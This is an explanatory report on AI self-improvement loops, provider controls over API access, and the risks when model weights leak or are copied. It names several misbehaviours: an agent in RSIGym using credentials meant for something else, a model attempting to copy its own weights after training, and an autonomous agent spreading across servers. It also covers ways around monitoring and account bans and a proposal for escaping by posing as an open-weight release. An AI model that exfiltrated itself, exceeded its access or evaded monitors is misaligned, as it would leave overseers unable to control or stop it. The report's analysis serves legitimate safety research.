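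Training cost a median of only $62.51 per run. However, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the worked solutions in all of these runs, whichever agent was in charge. Some of the improvement was therefore distillation from a stronger model, and an agent trying to improve the strongest model available has no stronger model to learn from.

In RSIGym, agents could change the training data, the training settings and the harness together. Six agents each worked on five benchmarks, and the target model's score rose in 29 of the 30 cases. With Opus 5 as the agent, the score on competition mathematics rose from 31.7% to 97.8%. When Meng and colleagues let Opus 5 change only the training data, the results barely changed. The model succeeded on six more of 300 attempts on SWE-bench and five fewer of 267 on Terminal-Bench. The harness probably produced much of the combined gain. On mathematics, for instance, the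 new harnesses collected several answers from the model and combined them.

Training could still help a lot. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash traced an early failure to badly formed tool calls, then trained the model on 227 records of complete attempts. The model's score on 30 SWE-bench tasks rose from 34.4% to 60.0% with the harness unchanged.

#### When the agent trains its own model

In all of these tests, one model trained another. In two separate small experiments, the model doing the research was also the one being trained, and neither experiment produced a better model.

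| Agent | Model it trained | Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.5-35B | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 12% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.5-35B | SWE-bench Verified, 30 tasks | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, without internet | Qwen3.5-35B | Terminal-Bench, 89 tasks | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Itself | SWE-bench Pro, 100 tasks | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Itself | SkillsBench, 37 tasks | 56.7% | 56.3% |

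After the six-task test described in the previous section, Qwen3.8-27B chose a version of itself trained on 472 examples. Another version, trained on 856 examples, scored 0.58, the same as the untrained model. The lower score seems more likely to be due to luck than to too much data, because the test had only six tasks and there was no gain across all 37.

The agent made seven attempts at fine-tuning Kimi K2.6, at an estimated cost of $739. The versions it tested scored between 8% and 22%, while the original model scored 33%. The 22% came from a dummy run to check whether training itself was doing the damage. This run used one very short example, a single training step and a negligible learning rate, so the resulting model should have behaved almost exactly like the original. Chance could explain the gap, as could some difference in how the service ran the two models. In either case, part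 of the drop in the other attempts may not have come from training. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model was already too capable for this agent to find data that would improve it.

### Why the gains stall

An agent that trains its model on the model's own successes gets few examples from tasks the model rarely solves. If the agent makes eight attempts at each practice task, a task that the model solves half the time has a 99.6% chance of yielding at least one usable example, while a task that it solves 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance. The training file therefore fills up with things the model can already do, and training mostly makes it do them more reliably.

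Imperfect checkers make this worse on the tasks where improvement would be most valuable. If a checker passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model solves half of the tasks, then about 90% of the answers that pass are right. If the model solves only 2% of the tasks, about 16% of the answers that pass are right, and the model would be training mostly on mistakes. This fits the survey by Chen and colleagues, which found that self-training works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and degrades elsewhere.

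If the checker misses a recurring error, training can make that error more common, so it appears more often in the next batch of examples. Over many rounds, a model can also lose rarer kinds of answers, which researchers call model collapse. Hardly any of the experiments above trained on a retrained model's output for more than a few rounds, so they are too short to show much of this.

Ordinary data bugs did more damage in practice. In one RSIGym run, Opus 5 had to improve a model for Terminal-Bench by changing only the training data, without internet access. When it tried to route an evaluation through its own sandbox, the network rules blocked it. Opus 5 collected about 2,600 records of attempts and trained nine versions of the model. Most of these versions learned from files that merged the model's reasoning into its final messages, so they stopped reasoning before they acted. Opus 5 tested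 five of them, and they scored between 3.4% and 5.6%, even as the training set grew from 45 records to 1,691.

Opus 5 eventually found the cause. It trained a new version on 690 of the base model's own attempts, with the reasoning kept separate, and its score recovered to 10.1% in development. In the final test, this version solved 21 of 267 attempts, compared with 28 for the untrained model. After eleven and a half hours and $469, the agent was roughly back where it started. One of Kimi K2.6's attempts failed in a similar way because its conversion script dropped the results of tool calls from the records.

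Heavier training didn't help much. Meng and colleagues compared ten pairs of models in RSIGym, using the same harness and tasks within each pair. The more heavily trained model scored lower in eight of the pairs, though the tests were small and at best indicate the direction of the effect. Several agents also concluded that heavier training didn't help much and submitted models they had barely changed.

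Some of these obstacles are more lasting than others. A better agent will notice a broken file format sooner, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many post-training tasks for models to practise on. If the model running a loop learned from such practice, it should also get better at making later improvements, which would make the loop recursive. The shortage of examples beyond the model's ability is harder to fix, because that takes a stronger teacher, many more attempts, or a different starting model.

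### Training a successor

A developer can train a new model to start from, but this takes much more work than adding an adapter. It requires the developer's training code, data and computing clusters, and the weights of current models help to generate and check new training data. Official post-training alone takes thousands of GPU-hours, compared with ten in *PostTrainBench*. A fine-tuning API provides none of these resources, so an agent would have to work inside the developer's network to train a successor.

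Improving the training algorithm would also help the agent, since every later model would benefit. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research codebases and four hours on each to improve the algorithm. The benchmark then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a test that the agents could not access. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0. The average was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent's version scored below the original algorithm.

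The scale is harsh, because on some tasks a perfect score would require predicting real text with no uncertainty, which no model can do. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the same learning method and adjusted settings such as the length of the run. These averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed the learning method averaged 0.226. Higher reasoning effort made agents much more likely to change the learning method, so the extra reasoning may explain some of the difference.

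Choosing which experiments to run is another part of the job. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post, explains that a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same amount of computing. The post also quotes *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development, which argued that automated research would soon hit sharply diminishing returns unless the choice of experiments also improved, because hardware is limited and experiments take time. Researchers have studied this skill less than engineering.

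#### The pace inside Anthropic

None of these benchmarks measures how fast a developer is progressing. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

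The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the index, which included unreleased Anthropic models, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the contributions add up, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

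This is evidence of AI speeding up human researchers, who used it mostly as an assistant and remained in charge, but not yet of a model training its successor. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

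The exact figure is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them around 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. One person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor, particularly when experiments have to wait for computing time. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take more on trust than METR would have liked.

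METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish left that question open in the November 5 statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, but he promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stands against the policy.

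## What a provider can stop by controlling API access

When AutoGPT appeared in 2023, some people on AI safety forums were reassured that, although the program ran on the user's computer, its decisions came from GPT-4, which ran on OpenAI's servers. If a later version broke into a computing cluster, or got extra API keys and started many copies of itself, OpenAI could still stop every copy by refusing its requests. The agent would have to defeat OpenAI to keep going. No provider could stop an agent this way if it ran on an open-weight model.

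The argument is right about where the computing happens, but it also depends on the provider noticing the agent in time and identifying its requests, and on the agent having no other model to use.

### The recall of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Customers who used them through Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost access too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

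A provider can withdraw a hosted model worldwide at once, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. A government can also order the provider to withdraw the model. The legal basis for the Anthropic directive remains unclear. The government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review questions whether offering a hosted model counts as exporting it.

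The recall was an easy test of a provider's ability to cut off access, because Anthropic knew exactly which models to withdraw and did not have to find one agent among all its customers. Customers could also use an older Claude model or a competitor's model instead.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, an ability that worried the government. When Anthropic tested other models, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it supported restoring access to Fable 5. If the result is right, the recall removed access to a strong model, but the ability that prompted the recall remained available in other models.

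### What the everyday controls can see

Providers rarely withdraw a whole model. They mostly rely on narrower controls, each of which gives them a different view of the customer.

| Control | What the provider can see | What it can stop | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Who opened the account | Customers it already distrusts | Delay and less privacy |
| Keys and permissions | Which project is calling which model | Calls that the project has no permission to make | Extra setup work |
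| Rate and spending limits | How much the account uses | Runaway loops | Interrupted large jobs |
| Screening of requests | What goes into and out of the model | Work on forbidden topics | False alarms |
| Screening of fine-tuning | The training data and samples of the new model's answers | Training for harmful content | Rejection of harmless data |
| Staged and trusted access | Who applies, and why | Use of the strongest models by strangers | Waiting or exclusion |
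| Account revocation | Nothing new | Further calls from the account | Outages, sometimes for a whole organisation |

An identity check covers the person or company that opened the account, who may not be the one using it. Many developers build the API into products with thousands of users. OpenAI asks these developers to attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each user but doesn't reveal the user's name. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole organisation. The identifiers are optional, and a block works only if the developer stops the blocked person from opening another account. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so mistakes are hard to fix.

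A provider can limit permissions to much less than a whole account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval to use its specialised security models applies only to a particular person or service, project and model. For GPT-6 Cyber, the customer also has to list the network addresses that may send requests, so a thief who copies the API key can't use it from an address that isn't listed. The list won't stop the customer's own agent from misusing the key, since its requests come from an approved address.

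Spending limits work best against an agent that wastes money. *RSIBench-Data* showed that a useful training run can be cheap, and a limit low enough to prevent one would also hinder a lot of ordinary software development.

### Screening requests

A provider has to examine an account's requests to find out what the account is doing. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests are repeatedly rated high-risk gets errors and a warning email. If those requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks.

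Seven days is a long time for a self-improving agent, since *RSIBench-Data* limited its runs to 16 hours. But most self-improvement loops would never trigger the seven-day period. OpenAI describes these checks mainly as a defence against dangerous biology and chemistry, and a harness loop looks like ordinary coding.

Anthropic screens Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for forbidden topics. They check everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. After the June recall, it added a classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the method Amazon had found. This classifier also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

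Such mistakes can also cost honest users money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. It does this only in the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes, including the development of frontier language models.

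#### Watching the agent instead of the user

One of OpenAI's newer controls is closer to the off switch that people imagined in 2023. The system, described in *Misalignment monitoring*, checks a customer's agent for signs that it has misunderstood its instructions, for instance before it deletes something or sends sensitive data elsewhere. It examines the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it can stop the conversation, which OpenAI offers no general way to resume.

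The agent keeps working during the review rather than waiting for approval. If a review took one minute and the agent ran a command every five seconds, 12 more commands would run before the stop. OpenAI warns that a stop doesn't undo earlier actions, and that even a successful block doesn't prove the agent has stopped working. Whether it has stopped depends on the customer's harness, which may still have commands waiting.

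Coverage also varies. For some types of request, the system can only send an alert, and it doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older interfaces. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for important actions. Because the monitor looks for agents that stray from what the user wants, it also may not flag an agent running a self-improvement loop that a customer asked for.

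### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic has tried to screen for AI development. When it launched Fable 5, it openly redirected requests about hacking, biology and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still answered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, but Anthropic made those answers less useful without telling the user. Its methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and adding a small amount of extra training.

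The limits targeted tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. As the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out, Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card but not in the launch announcement.

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work, and both remain in the revised version of its *System Card* (2026). First, it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Second, its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, though the people most willing to break those terms would ignore the ban.

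The forum post suggests a reason that might explain the secrecy, which the other two do not. If a block is visible, attackers know whether each attempt has worked and can keep adjusting until one gets through. They learn much less from a slightly worse answer. One commenter expected a capable state to learn to recognise the weakened answers anyway. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the full-strength model has nothing to compare the answers with.

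#### The objections

The response was hostile, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared it would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

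The most practical objection was that users can't report a false alarm they never see, so Anthropic would have lost much of the feedback it needs to improve the classifier. Safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, couldn't tell whether the limits affected them. When the target is so rare, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms. At a rate of 0.03%, it would flag 300 requests in a million. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary request in 10,000, about 100 of those 300 would be false alarms.

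Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that the policy would let the frontier keep advancing and make power more concentrated, because Anthropic was hindering outsiders while using its best model for its own frontier research. Howard doesn't want to slow down recursive self-improvement, but he said a company that does should stop using its own best model for that research and let everyone else have it.

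His argument overlooks that other developers could also use the model to catch up and then push the frontier forward themselves. But he was right that the policy did not restrict the leading company's own self-improvement.

#### What remains of the limits

Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days of the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company would now show users when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason, according to Fortune (2026). It warned that this change might cause more false alarms at first. One user on the forum reported losing access to Fable 5 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper.

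The restriction itself still applied to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in October 2026. Anthropic said at the time that it covered a "narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks", including training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described Fable 5's filters as stricter than those of other leading models, even after the reversal.

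These limits have little effect on the loops in the previous two sections. They mostly cover the large-scale engineering needed to train a successor, and Anthropic's examples don't include changes to a harness or to a small model's training data. A redirected agent also keeps working with a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which is still capable enough for this purpose that it achieved one of the large gains in *RSIBench-Data*.

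### Screening fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines how to measure the damage reliably. A provider can check for problems before and after a training run.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks for models of the GPT-4 generation. Microsoft first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the fine-tuning job fails if the scan finds too much. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the new model. If too many answers are harmful, the customer can't deploy the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists the 13 categories in which OpenAI tests its customers' fine-tuned models. Each category has its own pass mark.

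These checks can miss dangerous fine-tuning and block harmless fine-tuning. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that training data can look innocent and still produce a dangerous model, and that such a model may behave well during testing. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean dataset as unsafe without explaining why. Another said they had spent time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later.

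None of the 13 categories covers whether the model has become better at programming or at improving agents. A file of correct bug fixes should pass easily, although it is what a self-improving coding agent would submit. To catch this kind of self-improvement, a provider would have to look for patterns across jobs, such as an account that repeatedly trains a model on the previous version's work.

OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing ones won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's timetable. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4.1 is on 14 January 2027. Ending the service will stop this kind of loop more completely than any screening, but it will also take fine-tuning away from every honest customer.

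### Training without holding the weights

Most fine-tuning APIs train a model on a file, using a method the provider chose. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, lets customers design the method themselves while the model stays on the company's machines. It opened to the public in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Thinking Machines describes it as a managed service that trains low-rank adapters, the small add-ons explained in the previous section, for open-weight models.

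A customer's program controls the training through a few simple calls:

1. It creates a new adapter on Thinking Machines' servers.
2. It sends a batch of examples and a rule for scoring the model's output. The server works out how each number in the adapter should change to improve the score.
3. It tells the server to apply the changes.
4. It asks the updated model for new answers, scores them on the customer's own computer, and uses them to prepare the next batch.

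These steps are enough for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The customer never needs to load the large model or know how it works. However, later batches may contain answers that the model has not yet written, so the provider can't inspect all of the data in advance and has to monitor the training as it happens.

Tinker customers can download their finished adapter (Thinking Machines, *Downloading Weights*), merge it with the open-weight base model and run the result elsewhere (Thinking Machines, *Manage Checkpoints*). Closing the account after that stops further training on Tinker, but the customer can still use the trained model.

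The same design would give a provider much more control over a closed model, because a downloaded adapter is useless without the model. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* already makes this distinction. The right to download covers certain open models but not the company's own, unless the company agrees otherwise.

The design may be most useful inside AI companies. In *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that 90% of the staff who fine-tune models at leading developers do so on machines that can read the weights. These staff, or an AI agent with the same access, could copy the weights or run the model without leaving a record. If they had to train through an interface like Tinker's, they would need to break into the servers behind it to do either.

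By the same estimate, most research at these companies could work this way. The main exception is research on the internals of large models, which requires direct access to the weights. Redwood received early access to Tinker in return for bug reports, but its argument is about the design and would apply to any company's version. Nobody yet knows how reliably a provider can detect harmful training done through the permitted calls.

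### Trusted access and revocation

Providers increasingly give their strongest or least restricted models only to customers they have vetted. Mythos 5 went to organisations that defend important software. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, at first limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that the US government had vetted. In OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, customers need separate approval as well as proof of identity to get a specialised model.

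With fewer customers to watch, a provider can know more about each one and notice unusual behaviour sooner. But a stolen or misused account is more dangerous, because it comes with fewer safeguards. OpenAI therefore tells approved customers to check each sensitive action against the agreed scope of the work, and to block the action if no reviewer is available. Customers run these checks themselves, so OpenAI can't enforce them directly.

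People outside the programmes have to wait for access. In August 2026, Anthropic still redirected many questions about viruses, poisons and the design of molecules, and acknowledged that this meant Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It planned a trusted-access route for biologists.

If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can close the account. Thinking Machines reserves the right to suspend or end access without notice. OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation over suspicious security work if the organisation hasn't labelled its users individually. It accepts that this will sometimes affect honest researchers, who can appeal if they need access back within seven days.

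Revoking a customer's API access stops model calls from that account, but the customer keeps the improved harness and any downloaded adapter. Thinking Machines tries to give departing customers 30 days to collect their data and permitted weights, unless it closed the account for breaching its terms.

### Ways around the switch

A stolen or shared key can defeat controls that check only the account, because its requests appear to come from the rightful owner. Thinking Machines makes customers responsible for everything that happens on their accounts and requires them to report stolen passwords, so it relies partly on the victim to notice. In RSIGym, Opus 5 used valid credentials meant for something else, and catching it required a monitor that watched the agent's behaviour.

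Someone with several accounts can divide a self-improvement loop among them. If each account had a $1,000 limit, 22 accounts could have covered the cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run. Testing, probably the largest expense, is easy to divide because the tests don't depend on each other. A provider can look for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or unusual patterns of work. But closer monitoring intrudes more on honest customers, and companies with many projects have good reasons to hold several accounts.

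Switching providers is harder to prevent. An evolved harness can work with another company's model, so an agent that loses access to Claude can continue with GPT or an open-weight model, perhaps less effectively. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. That should help them respond consistently, but they won't learn from it which customers the others have cut off. In 2023, GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that losing it would have severely limited an agent. By 2026, losing access to one provider mostly delays an agent, unless it needs an ability that only that provider's model has.

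The agents best placed to improve their own models work for the developers and don't use the public API. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He also transcribed an Anthropic investor video in which co-founder Tom Brown said that Mythos had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help. Claude had adapted or written nearly all of the low-level code.

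This is close to the work Anthropic restricts for Fable 5's public users. Inside the company, customer terms and account bans don't apply, and the people who would have to switch the agent off benefit from its work. The developer can still give its agents limited keys and record every call, but these controls work only if the agents can't read the weights directly, because an agent that can read them doesn't need the API to run the model.

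## What is lost when weights leak, are published or are copied

Every control in the previous section depends on the model running on the provider's computers. Someone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without an account, so the provider can't cut off their access. The provider also can't see their requests or run its classifiers on them. They can retrain the model on any data, including data that undoes its safety training.

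The provider also loses the chance to correct a mistake. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the government's order of June 2026 would have come three days too late. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The provider of a closed model could add a filter the next day. Z.AI can improve its next model, but people who have already downloaded GLM 5.3 can keep using it as it is.

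### What the holder still needs

A copy of a model's weights is a very large file that does nothing until someone runs it. According to a report on securing weights by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, running it requires only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Anyone with a copy also avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

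Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives an idea of the computing power. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill

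$$\frac{1{,}560}{80} = 19.5$$

of them. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, which makes three servers the practical minimum. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, give a rental price of $5–8 an hour for two H100s and $1–2 for one A100, an older GPU.

| Setup | Model it can run | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A100 | Qwen3.6-27B | $1–2 | $700–1,500 |
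| 24 H100s | Kimi K3, with little memory to spare | $60–96 | $44,000–70,000 |
| 64 H100s | Kimi K3, for many users at once | $160–256 | $117,000–187,000 |

The last row uses the number of GPUs in a setup Mozilla lists for Kimi K3. The figures are rough because newer GPUs have more memory and cost more, but a year on 24 H100s would cost less than $1 million, which a medium-sized company or a successful criminal group could afford.

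The holder also needs someone who can set up the software. For an open-weight model, this is routine work with free programs. A stolen closed model is harder to run, because the thief must also steal the developer's software or adapt similar programs.

### Theft and accidental leaks

The buyers with the most to gain from stolen weights already have computing power. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the best target is a model the public can't use yet, particularly one that speeds up AI research. If such a model made its developer's research five times faster, a rival that stole it could get the same speedup.

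An insider may be able to steal AI secrets without breaking in. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). RAND notes that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture. Terabytes of weights are too much to memorise, so a thief has to take them out as files, which defenders can look for.

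Accidental leaks have taken even less effort. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and by 8 March The Verge had reported that it had leaked online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked. RAND cites both reports when it counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta could ask websites to remove LLaMA, but it had no way to find the copies on people's own disks. When a developer shares weights with many outsiders, a single careless recipient can leak them.

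A public leak lets anyone study the model, including people who build defences. A thief who keeps the weights secret may be the only outsider with a copy for months, and the developer may never find out about the theft.

### Deliberate release

A developer that publishes the weights gives up the same controls, but it chooses when to do so and can test the model first. RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies once the weights are public. The main safety objection, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains, is that malicious users can alter an open-weight model to get around its safeguards, and the developer has very little control over how they use it.

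Licences offer weak protection. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights. Some developers are becoming more restrictive. Moonshot tightened the terms for Kimi K3, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed after years of publishing Llama models, but neither decision affects the weights people already have.

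Open release also has defenders. In July 2026, after the White House suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models. @IT describes one practical reason, which is that the missing filters that help attackers can also help their victims. When Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was attacked, the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help, so the company used GLM for its defence.

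### When an agent copies its own weights

In the cases so far, people moved the weights. In September 2023, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed measuring whether a model could steal its own weights and copy them to a server that its owner doesn't control. He made the proposal in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

By his definition, an owner controls a model if they can take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. For the near future, he suggested simply checking whether the model is running on the owner's servers. If it is, the owner can stop it after an accident and limit further harm. After an escape, the owner has to ask strangers to shut down their machines, and some won't answer.

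Once a model can escape, the developer's safety case depends on the model not trying to, and Leike thought the developer should have to prove that it wouldn't. He wanted companies to test models against their actual staff and systems, because a model's ability to escape depends on how well the company protects the weights. Better security stops more models from escaping, but any model that still gets out will be more capable and so more dangerous.

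#### Would an escaped model fall behind?

Leike expected an escaped model to become outdated. To keep up with the frontier, it would need a huge number of GPUs and world-class research skills. If it had those skills, recursive self-improvement would already be possible, and the original owner could use it too, with far more hardware. He thought an escaped model was more likely to find a way to pay its cloud bills, perhaps through crime.

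The experiments described earlier mostly support him. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B failed to improve themselves through training, and METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up, so a stolen copy would now fall behind sooner than in 2023. But the copy would remain as capable as it was when it was stolen. It could still improve its harness, and if computing prices keep falling, it will get cheaper to run. Another AI developer that obtained the copy would also have the hardware that Leike assumed the model would lack.

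The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, suggests another way an escaped model could get its computing paid for, which is to pose as an open-weight release from an unknown start-up. Hosting companies rush to offer every strong new open-weight model, so others would pay to run it. He guesses that a model like Claude Mythos needs 20 or 30 of the newest data-centre GPUs, and somebody would notice if it took over that much hardware. The original developer would probably recognise the disguised model before long, but couldn't take back the published weights.

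Goedecke admits that getting the weights is probably the hardest part, and his plan doesn't make that any easier. The model would also have less freedom than the word "escape" suggests. Each copy would work on a customer's task on a host's servers, and the host could log its requests or switch it off. None of the copies would remember escaping. But no single company could switch off all of them.

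#### What the measurements show

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade published a test of the whole process. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a language model and harness there, and get the copy to answer requests. An attempt succeeded if the copy responded.

| Agent | Released | Weights it copied | Successes, excluding refusals |
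|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The older Claude models struggled with the ordinary engineering needed to get the copy running, not with breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 attempts but rarely got the copy running. Opus 4.6 was much better at this step. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy started the next attack without human help.

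The targets were easy, however. Each had a known type of flaw, no active defences and a password stored where an intruder could find it. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack and made sure the server had suitable GPUs. Finding such a server on the open internet would probably be the hardest part. GPT-5.4 also refused 46 of 82 times, so it succeeded in only 15% of all attempts.

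The agents were following instructions, so the experiment measured ability. Air and colleagues report that success on the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts. Models have tried to copy themselves under special conditions, however. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

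The leading companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. In 2026, Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. These changes are harder to defend because self-replication test results, once low, have risen.

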